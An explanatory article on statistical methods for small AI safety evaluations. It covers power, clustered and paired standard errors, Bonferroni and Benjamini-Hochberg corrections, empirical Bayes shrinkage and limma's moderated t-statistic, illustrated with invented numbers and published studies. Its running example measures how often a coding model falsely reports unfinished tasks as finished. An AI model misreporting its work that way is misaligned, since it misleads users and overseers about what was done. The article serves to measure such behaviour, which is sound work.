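# Using earlier results to strengthen a new AI evaluation: empirical Bayes methods in hypothesis testing

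## Hypothesis tests and the problem of small safety evaluations

Empirical Bayes methods use data on many related quantities to learn more about each one. For example, a biologist who measures thousands of genes can use the whole set to estimate how large the differences between healthy and diseased tissue tend to be, then use that estimate to interpret the noisy result for any single gene. Statisticians developed most of these methods for genomics and clinical trials. AI developers have similar data, since they run many small safety evaluations on each new model and have the results from earlier models. Applying empirical Bayes to those results is still largely a proposal.

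An evaluation is a study that measures how an AI model behaves on a set of prompts or tasks. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities. The results inform decisions about whether to deploy a model, which safeguards to include and what to focus on in the next round of safety training. Much of this evidence is comparative. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. The better score may reflect a better model, or only chance in which prompts were sampled and how the model answered them. Hypothesis tests are meant to distinguish between these explanations, but they often can't when the sample is small.

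### Testing a single evaluation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer measures how often an old and a new coding model report a task as finished when it is not. The developer gives 200 prompts to the old model and 200 different prompts to the new one. The old model makes a false report on 14 prompts (7%) and the new model on 26 (13%), so the observed difference is six percentage points. The effect is the true difference, which the developer would find with an unlimited supply of such prompts.

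The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that the effect is zero. To test it, the developer needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the observed difference. With *n* prompts per model and an overall rate *p*, the standard error is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 10% and 200 prompts per model, it is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.03, or three percentage points. Dividing the observed difference of six points by the standard error gives the test statistic, *z* = 6/3 = 2. If the null hypothesis is true, *z* approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

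The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction as extreme, and its p-value here is 0.046. A one-sided test counts only rises, which halves the p-value to 0.023. The usual rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which fixes the type I error rate, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, at 5%. In this example, the two-sided test rejects when the observed difference exceeds 5.9 points in either direction, and the one-sided test rejects when the observed rise exceeds 4.9 points. A safety team that worries only about regressions can reasonably use the one-sided test, provided it picks the direction before seeing the data and accepts that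 the test can never confirm an improvement.

Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given effect is real. Suppose the new model's true rate is six points higher. The observed difference scatters around six with a standard error of three, so it exceeds the two-sided threshold of 5.9 points only about 52% of the time. The one-sided test detects the rise about 64% of the time. For a true rise of three points, these probabilities fall to 17% and 26%. "No significant change" from such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 390 prompts per model for the six-point rise and nearly 1,600 for the three-point one, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

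The running example is a developer with 40 evaluations of this kind. All the numbers are invented. Each evaluation compares a new model with its predecessor on 200 fresh prompts per model. The behaviour rates are near 10%, and the standard error of each difference is three percentage points.

Samples of that size are common in published work. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report that commonly used safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers cut them further, sometimes to 40 or 50. They also reworked a 2024 comparison by researchers at OpenAI, who had argued that reasoning models such as their o1 comply with fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones. Part of the evidence for fewer refusals came from XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues estimated, by counting pixels on a published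 chart, that o1 answered 232 of the 250 correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. That gap of four percentage points has a standard error of 2.6 points, so *z* is 1.55 and the p-value is 0.12, above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance.

The gap may well have been real, but the public sample was too small to settle the matter. With 250 prompts, a test like this one detects a true four-point difference only about a third of the time, and 80% power would need around 820 prompts per model. OpenAI's researchers also had larger internal datasets that supported the original claim.

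### Getting the standard error right

Everything in a test hangs on the standard error, and the simple formula is right only under certain conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out the alternatives for language models. He treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The target is the model's average score over that whole population, and the questions at hand are a sample from it. The score on question *i* then splits into two parts, *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + εᵢ. The first part, *x*ᵢ, is the model's expected score on that question, and εᵢ is the randomness of one particular answer. The variance of the average score is

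(Var(*x*) + average Var(ε)) / *n*.

Sampling several answers to each question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage or one question in many languages, and scores within a group tend to be correlated. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding, for every pair of questions in the same group, the product of their scores' deviations from the mean. If all the questions in a group always get the same score, the group counts as a single observation. On data from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the simple one on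 the reading test RACE-H, 1.9 times on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM and 3 times on the reading test DROP.

An error of that kind badly distorts the type I error rate. Suppose the 200 prompts in one of the invented evaluations were really 40 scenarios, each in five rewordings that always produced the same behaviour. The true standard error would be 6.7 points. An analyst who used 3 points instead would raise a false alarm about 38% of the time while believing the rate was 5%.

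Pairing helps the developer by reducing the standard error. When both models answer the same questions, Miller computes the standard error from the question-by-question differences in their scores. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels, and the variance falls by twice the covariance of the two models' scores, divided by *n*. In the running example, giving both models the same 200 prompts would reduce the standard error from 3 points to 2.1 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Power against a six-point rise would go from 52% to 81%, the same gain as from doubling the sample. A developer who can still run the old model on the new prompts should do that before trying more complex methods. The XSTest reanalysis couldn't use pairing, because a chart of totals doesn't show which prompts each model got right. The running example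 keeps the two sets of prompts separate for simplicity, and because old models are not always available to run again.

Standard errors of this kind don't account for grading mistakes. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, Beyer and colleagues found o1 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a p-value of 0.004 when an automated judge did the scoring. With human grades, the two models scored 92% and 90%, and the p-value was 0.38. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows by simulation that tests run directly on AI judges' scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo's remedy is to have people label a small part of the sample, estimate the judge's bias from those labels, and correct the test accordingly.

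### Forty tests at once

A 5% type I error rate applies to a single test. If none of the 40 behaviours changed between the old model and the new one, the developer should still expect two false rejections, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. With 40 tests and a family-wise limit of 5%, each p-value has to fall below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, and the 5% can be divided unequally among them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one false difference appeared in 19%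 of the runs without correction and in 4% with Bonferroni. The paper also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before the correction, and three remained significant after it.

The Bonferroni correction greatly reduces the power of small evaluations. In the running example, a developer that applies it to all 40 evaluations tests each one at 0.00125. At that level, a two-sided test needs an observed difference of 9.7 points to reach significance. Its power against a true six-point rise is 11%, so the developer would miss nearly nine in ten regressions of that size.

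A looser standard allows some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of the flagged results. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no rejections. Suppose ten of the 40 behaviours truly rose by six points and the other 30 did not change. Uncorrected two-sided tests would on average flag about five of the real changes and 1.5 of the unchanged behaviours, so between a fifth and a quarter of the flags would be false.

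The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the FDR in 1995. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the FDR the analyst will accept. The procedure finds the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit and rejects that null hypothesis together with all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, the FDR is then at most *q*, and the guarantee also holds under some kinds of positive dependence. Here are the five smallest of 40 invented p-values, with *q* at 5%:

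| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 |

Bonferroni rejects only the first null hypothesis, while Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the first three, provided the other 35 p-values all lie above their limits. The second p-value misses its own limit, but its null hypothesis is still rejected because the third p-value meets its limit. The developer gives up any assurance about a particular item on the list, since the FDR describes the list as a whole. When no behaviour has changed, every rejection is false, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

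### What developers report

Developers publish many of these comparisons in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, covers topics including biological and chemical risks, automated AI research, cyberattack skills, harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, the hijacking of agents through planted instructions, and honesty. Most of it compares the new model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

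Many of the safety results in the Sonnet 5 card have margins of error, which vary widely. The overall rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, was 96.65% ± 0.15% for Sonnet 5 and 97.71% ± 0.13% for Sonnet 4.6. Margins that narrow imply well over 10,000 responses, enough to show a one-point drop clearly. Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately in 88% ± 3% of longer conversations about child safety, compared with 92% ± 3% for Sonnet 4.6, a gap that Anthropic describes as within the margin of error. A margin of ±3% corresponds to about 450 independent conversations if it is a 95% interval, or about 120 if it is a single standard error. When the same evaluation was run with the Claude.ai app's system prompt, the rates were 96% ± 2% for Sonnet 5 and 85% ± 4% for Sonnet 4.6, a significant difference under either interpretation of the margins.

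The card also reports a test of skill at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Sonnet 5 reached the halfway grade in 33 of 250 trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 22. Anthropic calls this a slightly stronger performance but gives no margin of error, so readers have to test the difference themselves. A simple two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.12, the same as for XSTest. This p-value is doubtful because the 250 trials were five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, the clustered design Miller warns about.

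This is careful reporting by the standards of the field. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, and he found almost no guidance on which methods to use for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Better reporting would show readers the uncertainty, but it wouldn't increase the evaluations' statistical power.

More prompts would increase the test's power, but they cost money, and some evaluations need expert graders or long agentic tasks, so a developer with 40 evaluations can't easily make all of them four times as large. For each new comparison, though, the developer already has results from the same evaluation on earlier models, along with 39 other comparisons from the same release. These can help it interpret a new result. A six-point jump in a behaviour rate is more surprising if the rate moved by only a point or so in each of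 the last five releases than if it, instead, swung widely. However, the old results concern other models, and often other evaluation settings, so the developer can't simply add them to the new sample. The question is whether they can increase the power of a new test while its type I error rate stays at 5%, and by how much.

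## Shrinking estimates, and why a shrunken estimate is not a valid test

The oldest way to use related results is to adjust the estimate. If most of a developer's 40 evaluations show small changes, a measured jump of six points in one of them is probably part real and part luck, so the best guess at the true change is less than six points. This adjustment is called shrinkage because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a value based on related data. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, and several research groups have already applied it to AI evaluations. But a shrunken estimate is not a valid hypothesis test, and a developer who uses it as one can raise several times more false alarms than intended.

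### From Robbins to James and Stein

The statistician Herbert Robbins posed the problem in 1951 with a simple case. An analyst observes many unknown quantities, each equal to +1 or −1, once each with random noise added. If the analyst considers each quantity alone, the natural guess is the sign of its observation. But the average of all the observations, ȳ, also carries information about how common each value is. As *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) explains, Robbins suggested estimating the share of +1s as (ȳ + 1)/2 and revising every guess accordingly. If ȳ is 0.8, the estimated share is 90%. With noise of standard deviation 1, an observation of −0.5 is then about three times as likely to come from a +1 as from a −1.

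Robbins introduced the name "empirical Bayes" in 1956. In the same year Charles Stein proved a result that many statisticians found hard to believe. When an analyst estimates three or more normal means at once, some other estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations, whatever the true means are. Stein and his student Willard James published an explicit formula in 1961. For *k* observations with noise variance σ², it multiplies each observation *y* by

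1 − (*k* − 2)σ² / Σ*y*².

The more widely the observations spread, the less the formula shrinks them. The formula contains no prior, but *Regularization and Bayesian Learning in Dynamical Systems* (2015) shows that its shrinkage fraction, (*k* − 2)σ²/Σ*y*², is an unbiased estimate of the fraction by which a Bayesian would shrink the observations if the true means came from a normal distribution centred on zero.

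### The normal-normal model

The standard version of that Bayesian calculation has two parts. In the sampling model, a study's estimate *y* follows a normal distribution around its true effect θ, with variance σ². The linking model relates the studies by assuming that each θ comes from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and variance τ². In the running example, σ is the three-point standard error of each evaluation, μ is the average true change across evaluations, and τ measures how much the true changes vary between behaviours.

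By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ after seeing *y* is proportional to

exp(−(*y* − θ)²/2σ²) × exp(−(θ − μ)²/2τ²).

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in θ gives another normal distribution, called the posterior. Its precision, meaning one divided by its variance, is the sum of the two precisions, 1/σ² + 1/τ². Its mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

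posterior mean = *wy* + (1 − *w*)μ, where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The posterior variance is *w*σ². If true effects vary a lot compared with the noise, *w* is close to one and the estimates barely move. If they hardly vary, *w* is close to zero and the estimates move almost all the way to μ. Statisticians call *w* = 1 no pooling, *w* = 0 complete pooling, and anything in between partial pooling.

A pure Bayesian would choose μ and τ² from prior knowledge, whereas empirical Bayes estimates them from the studies. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods for economists, gives the simplest recipe. It estimates μ as the average of all the *y*s, and τ² as the variance of the *y*s minus the average squared standard error. The subtraction is needed because noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true effects.

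One of their examples uses test scores from elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. The estimated effects of 172 school-grades on pupils' scores had a standard deviation of 0.121, and the average standard error was 0.052. Removing the noise left a standard deviation of 0.109 for the true effects, so most of the variation between schools was real and the estimates needed only modest shrinking.

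Small safety evaluations would probably need much more shrinkage. Suppose the 40 invented differences average one point and have a variance of 13. Subtracting the noise variance of 9 leaves τ² = 4, so τ is two points and *w* is 4/13, or 0.31. A measured rise of six points shrinks to 0.31 × 6 + 0.69 × 1, or about 2.5 points.

With only 40 studies, the estimate of τ² is rough: it is 4, with a standard error of about 3. When the true value is 4, the recipe gives a negative estimate a little under 10% of the time. An analyst who then sets τ² to zero would report the same change for all 40 behaviours. Hull and Kolesár point to corrections that keep the estimate positive. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model instead puts priors on μ and τ and averages over their plausible values.

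### What the guarantee covers

Shrinkage lowers the squared error on average over all the effects. When every study has the same standard error and the analyst knows μ and τ², the average squared error falls from σ² to *w*σ². In the running example it falls from 9 to 2.8, a cut of 69%. The cut is slightly smaller when the analyst has to estimate μ and τ². The effects don't need to follow a normal distribution. Hull and Kolesár prove that the result also holds when the effects are a fixed list rather than random draws, with μ and τ² as the list's mean and variance. If the standard errors differ, their proof also requires either that the most unusual effects don't tend to have the largest standard errors or that no effect lies very far from the rest.

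There is no such guarantee for any single effect. Shrinking reduces the noise in an estimate but biases it towards μ, and for an effect far from μ, the bias adds more error than the noise reduction removes. Hull and Kolesár's result implies that the shrunken estimate does worse than the raw one whenever the true effect is further from μ than √(2τ² + σ²), which is 4.1 points in the running example. A behaviour that truly rose by six points is five points from the average. Its shrunken estimate would average about 2.5 points, with an expected squared error of 12.8, compared with 9 for the raw estimate. Shrinkage is therefore least accurate for large regressions, which a safety team most wants to find.

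Medical statisticians face the same trade-off when they estimate how well a drug works in small groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials with 25 subgroups. Every shrinkage method had a lower overall error than the unshrunk estimates in every scenario. However, the unshrunk estimates had very little bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Using one overall estimate for every subgroup gave misleading intervals when the subgroups really differed. In the worst subgroup, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 2% to 39% of the time, depending on the scenario.

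### Uses in AI evaluation

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested shrinkage in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, where the aim was to estimate a language model's accuracy on each topic when some topics have only about ten questions. Their estimator uses the same weight as the normal-normal model, but shrinks each topic's observed accuracy toward a regression's prediction for that topic instead of a common mean μ. They ran four small open models on 12 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they drew a small sample of questions, computed the estimates, and compared them with the accuracy on the full dataset, repeating this 1,000 times.

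The empirical Bayes estimates had on average 30% lower squared error than plain topic averages and 20% lower than the regression alone. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, and most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. That coverage is an average over topics, so the intervals can do much worse on individual topics. But on the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, the plain averages were already precise and the empirical Bayes estimates had 60% more squared error, though both errors were tiny.

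*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a more general tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models to results that come in layers, such as repeated attempts within questions, questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains, and partially pools the estimates at each layer. It was designed partly for agentic evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 data points.

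In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items gives about 78%, because most were reasoning items, whereas the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. The second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model found the same two differences, as expected with hundreds or thousands of items per benchmark. The third used GAIA, a set of 165 agentic tasks, with ten attempts per task. The models tended to pass a task every time or fail it every time, so the analysis needed a distribution that allows for such extremes. The true answer isn't known in any of the three examples, so they show how to use the method but not how much accuracy it adds.

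Neither project took its prior from a model's predecessor. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Don't Pass@k* and tried it on eight simulated models, each with its own success probability on 30 questions. They then generated 50,000 random sets of updated versions, and in about 86% of these sets the update changed the models' ranking. To rank the updated models, they added *D* old results per question to *N* new ones, as if all of them came from the new model.

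The old results improved the ranking when there were only a few new trials. With 16 old results per question, however, they made the ranking worse as new trials accumulated, because they kept pulling the estimates towards the old ranking. With 16 old results and four new ones, the new data get only about 18% of the weight. In the normal-normal model, the spread of past results determines that weight, but here the analyst picks *D* by hand, and Hariri and colleagues leave guidelines for choosing it to future work. Their simulation also redraws the difficulty of every question for each update. In practice, many of the same questions are probably hard for a model's successors, which would make old results more useful, but the simulation can't measure how much more.

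The clearest published case of partial pooling on a safety question is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with language models did, compared with five of the 76 without.

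With so few completions, the planned analysis had little power. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model that partially pooled the effect of language models across the five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. A risk ratio above 1 means the group with language models succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Unpooled risk ratio (95% interval) | Partially pooled risk ratio (95% interval) |
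|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | |
| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A new task of the same kind | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Pooling changed the estimate for the core tasks from a slight disadvantage to a modest advantage. It also narrowed the interval, whose upper end was 11 times its lower end without pooling and 3.4 times with it. A conventional analysis would have needed nearly four times as many participants to gain similar precision. The extra precision comes from assuming that language models help to a similar degree on different tasks, and five tasks are too few to check that well. Alternative statistical models gave similar pooled estimates, but their estimates for individual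 tasks differed. Both intervals for the core tasks still include 1, so neither analysis settles whether the language models helped.

### Why a credible interval is not a 5% test

A 95% credible interval contains the effect with 95% posterior probability. Declaring a change whenever a shrunken interval of this kind excludes zero is not a valid test, because the type I error rate can take almost any value. The same rule applied to an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a type I error rate of 5%.

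Suppose the developer has already run many evaluations of false reporting on the new model, and they suggest that the true rises have a mean of six points and a standard deviation of three. The developer uses this as the prior for one more evaluation, whose standard error is also three points. So σ = 3, μ = 6 and τ = 3, and the weight on the new data is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5. The posterior mean is (*y* + 6)/2. The posterior variance is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which makes the posterior standard deviation 2.12. The 95% credible interval is therefore

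(*y* + 6)/2 ± 1.96 × 2.12, or (*y* + 6)/2 ± 4.16.

The interval lies entirely above zero when (*y* + 6)/2 is more than 4.16, that is, when *y* is more than 2.3 points. If this behaviour did not change, *y* varies around zero with a standard deviation of three points, and it exceeds 2.3 points about 22% of the time. The interval lies entirely below zero only if *y* is under −14.3 points, which almost never happens. So the developer who expects a 5% false-alarm rate has one of about 22%. The rule would flag about nine of 40 unchanged behaviours.

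The rule detects a true six-point rise 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary one-sided test from the running example. It has more power only because it flags every rise above 2.3 points, a lower threshold than the ordinary test uses. A one-sided test with a 22% false-alarm rate would also detect the rise 89% of the time, without a prior.

More generally, the interval lies above zero when *y* exceeds 1.96σ/√*w* − μσ²/τ², so the prior mean directly moves the threshold. With σ and τ both at three points, it moves like this:

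| Prior mean (points) | Smallest observed change that counts as a rise | False-alarm rate | Power against a six-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 3.8% | 59% |
| 6 | 2.3 | 22% | 89% |
| 9 | −0.7 | 59% | 99% |

In the last row, the interval can show a rise even when the new model did slightly better in the sample. In the first row, a prior centred on no change makes the rule miss most six-point regressions. A developer who picks priors that look conservative may therefore get few false alarms but very little power.

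The decision rules proposed for AI evaluations can also have false positive rates well away from 5%, even when their priors carry almost no information. Luettgau and colleagues declare two models different when their 95% intervals don't overlap. If the intervals are equally wide and the models are equally good, that happens only about 0.6% of the time, so the rule is much stricter than a 5% test. Hariri and colleagues rank one model above another when the difference is more than 1.645 times its standard deviation, which they describe as 95% confidence in the order. Two equally good models would then get different ranks about 10% of the time, because either one can come out ahead by chance.

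Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This is risky for small evaluations, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. If one model succeeds on half of 5,000 prompts and another on 12 of 20, the second interval runs from roughly 39% to 78% and contains the first. The models would count as equivalent, even though the data are compatible with a gap of more than 25 points.

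### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept all of these calculations and still object that the type I error rate is the wrong quantity. It is the probability of a flag given that nothing changed, but the developer has already seen the flag and wants to know the probability that something changed. In the 22% example, the prior implies that only 2.3% of behaviours stayed level or improved. If that is right, these behaviours are so rare that they will make up only about 0.4% of those the rule flags, despite the high false-alarm rate for unchanged behaviours.

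For the three core tasks in the biology trial, the one-sided p-value was 0.759 and the posterior probability that language models helped was 77.8%. These figures look alike but mean very different things. The p-value gives no reason to reject the null hypothesis, and it uses only the nine people who completed the core tasks, fewer than half of whom had language models. The posterior probability also draws on everyone's results across all five tasks, and it leans towards a benefit.

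Luettgau and colleagues similarly argue against null-hypothesis tests because a non-significant p-value is inconclusive, while a posterior distribution shows how probable each size of difference is. They also argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything together. Shrinkage pulls in the extreme estimates that cause most false alarms when there are many tests, but it doesn't limit the family-wise error rate, as the nine false alarms among 40 unchanged behaviours show.

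The Bayesian reply is right about what the two numbers mean, but how convincing it is depends on whether the prior is right for the evaluation at hand. Suppose the developer changed the training data specifically to stop one kind of false report, and the change returned the rate to its old level. The prior still predicts a rise of six points, and the developer has a 22% chance of reporting a regression that didn't happen. Checking the prior against many past evaluations shows whether it is right on average, but it could still be wrong for this one.

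An outside reader, such as a regulator, who doubts the developer's prior has little reason to accept a posterior probability based on it, but can accept a 5% type I error rate that holds whatever the prior is. Shrunken estimates are useful for judging how large the changes are and which ones to investigate first. A claim that a particular behaviour changed needs a test with a fixed error rate, although a prior can still determine where some of these tests concentrate their power.

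## Borrowing information about noise: the moderated t-statistic

Shrinking the observed difference, the numerator of a test statistic, can push the false-alarm rate far from 5%. But earlier results can also help estimate the denominator, the standard error, because they show how much measurements of this kind vary by chance. A developer can use that information without assuming anything about whether the new model got better or worse.

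Borrowing information about noise only helps when the amount of noise is uncertain, as it often is when a developer can afford just a few runs of an AI agent. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, five times in each configuration. In 42% of the configurations, some runs finished and others did not, and comparing configurations reliably took about five runs of each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the spread between the six pairings' average scores. Even so, most researchers run an agent only once per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

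### Five runs of a costly agent task

Suppose a developer can run a long agent task only five times. In each run, the old and new models work on the same fresh version of the task, and a grader scores both from 0 to 100. The invented differences in score are −2, 1, 4, 6 and 6 points. Their mean is 3 points, and their sample variance is 48/4 = 12. The standard error is √(12/5) = 1.55, so the test statistic is 3/1.55 = 1.94.

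If the variance were known, the two-sided 5% threshold would be 1.96. Here the variance is estimated from only five runs, so the sample standard deviation can easily be a third of the true value or 1.7 times the true value. The t-test allows for this with a higher threshold, which depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of runs minus one. With 4 degrees of freedom, the threshold is 2.78 and the p-value is 0.12.

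Real evaluations can be this small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of agent configurations with five paired observations, which give 4 degrees of freedom. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.7.

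### Pooling the variance

Biologists met the same problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a handful of samples. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, gave the solution that most of them now use, through a software package called limma. It assumes that the true variances differ from gene to gene but cluster around a typical value *s*₀². Formally, 1/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *d*₀ degrees of freedom, divided by *d*₀*s*₀². The larger *d*₀ is, the more alike the true variances are. For a gene with sample variance *s*² on *d* degrees of freedom, the pooled variance is

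(*d*₀*s*₀² + *ds*²) / (*d*₀ + *d*).

The moderated t-statistic is the observed difference divided by a standard error based on this pooled variance. If the true difference is zero, the statistic follows a t-distribution with *d*₀ + *d* degrees of freedom, as if the other genes had supplied *d*₀ extra observations of the noise.

Suppose the developer's earlier agent evaluations give *s*₀² = 8 and *d*₀ = 10. The pooled variance is (10 × 8 + 4 × 12)/14 = 9.14, and the standard error falls to 1.35. The estimated change is still three points, so the moderated t is 3/1.35 = 2.22. With 14 degrees of freedom the threshold is 2.14, so the result is now significant (p = 0.04).

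Pooling can also remove a significant result. If five differences averaged 1.9 points and happened to have a sample variance of only 2, the ordinary t would be 3.0 and the developer would report a change. The pooled variance is 6.3, which gives a moderated t of 1.7. The variance of a small sample is often lower than the true variance, and when thousands of genes are tested, the ordinary t-test tends to select those whose sample variances are small by chance. In Smyth's data on zebrafish with a mutation in the gene BMP2, the moderated t ranked both copies of BMP2 on the array first, while the ordinary t did not.

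For a true change of four points and a true variance of 8, pooling raises the power of the two-sided test from 66% to 84%, and that of the one-sided test from 83% to 92%. The one-sided test gains power because the developer has to estimate the noise. If the noise were known, no prior could improve on the ordinary one-sided test at the same type I error rate. Estimating it from five runs raises the one-sided threshold from 1.64 to 2.13, and ten degrees of freedom from earlier results lower it to 1.76.

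The method estimates *d*₀ from the sample variances. If all the true variances were equal, the logarithms of the sample variances would still vary by a predictable amount. Any variation beyond that reflects real differences in noise, and the more there is, the smaller *d*₀ is. If there is none, limma sets *d*₀ to infinity and uses the same variance for every gene. In the two datasets Smyth analysed, *d*₀ was 4.2 and 3.7, so the 10 in the example is fairly high.

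Thousands of genes are enough to estimate *d*₀ well, but 40 evaluations with five runs each are not. If the true value were 10, the estimate would be infinite roughly one time in six. The effect would be modest, with a false-alarm rate of about 7% instead of 5%.

Clinical statisticians borrow variances from earlier studies rather than from parallel measurements, which is closer to what a developer would do across model generations. *Meta-analytic-predictive use of historical variance data* (Schmidli, Neuenschwander and Friede, 2017) presents a method for using those variances to design and analyse a new trial. The six earlier trials in its example had standard deviations between 9.41 and 12.11 (*data/SchmidliEtAl2017.R*). Applying Smyth's method to them gives a *d*₀ of about 115, though six trials are too few to estimate it precisely. When past studies agree this closely, a new study can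 treat its noise level as almost known.

### When the noise changes

The moderated t is valid only if the new evaluation's true variance comes from the same distribution as those of the earlier evaluations. Even then, the two-sided false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over that distribution. In the example, the rate is 3.6% for an evaluation with the typical variance and 9.8% for one with twice that variance.

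A new evaluation setting could shift the whole distribution. Suppose the developer gives its agents more tools and longer tasks, and this doubles the variance of every evaluation. The pooled variance is then usually too small, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 11% for the two-sided test and 9% for the one-sided test. The more weight history gets, the worse the error:

| Degrees of freedom from history (*d*₀) | Two-sided threshold | One-sided threshold | Two-sided false-alarm rate if the variance doubles |
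|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary t-test) | 2.78 | 2.13 | 5% |
| 4 | 2.31 | 1.86 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 11% |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1.64 | 17% |

If the new setting halved the variance instead, the rate with *d*₀ = 10 would drop to about 1.5%, and the test would waste power.

Changes of this size do happen. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they scored the finished programs on flights from a later year, the spread between runs halved. Doubling the spread instead would quadruple the variance and raise the false-alarm rate to about 18%. Noise also differs between models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, under the same conditions, the share of the same 50 tasks with unstable results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another.

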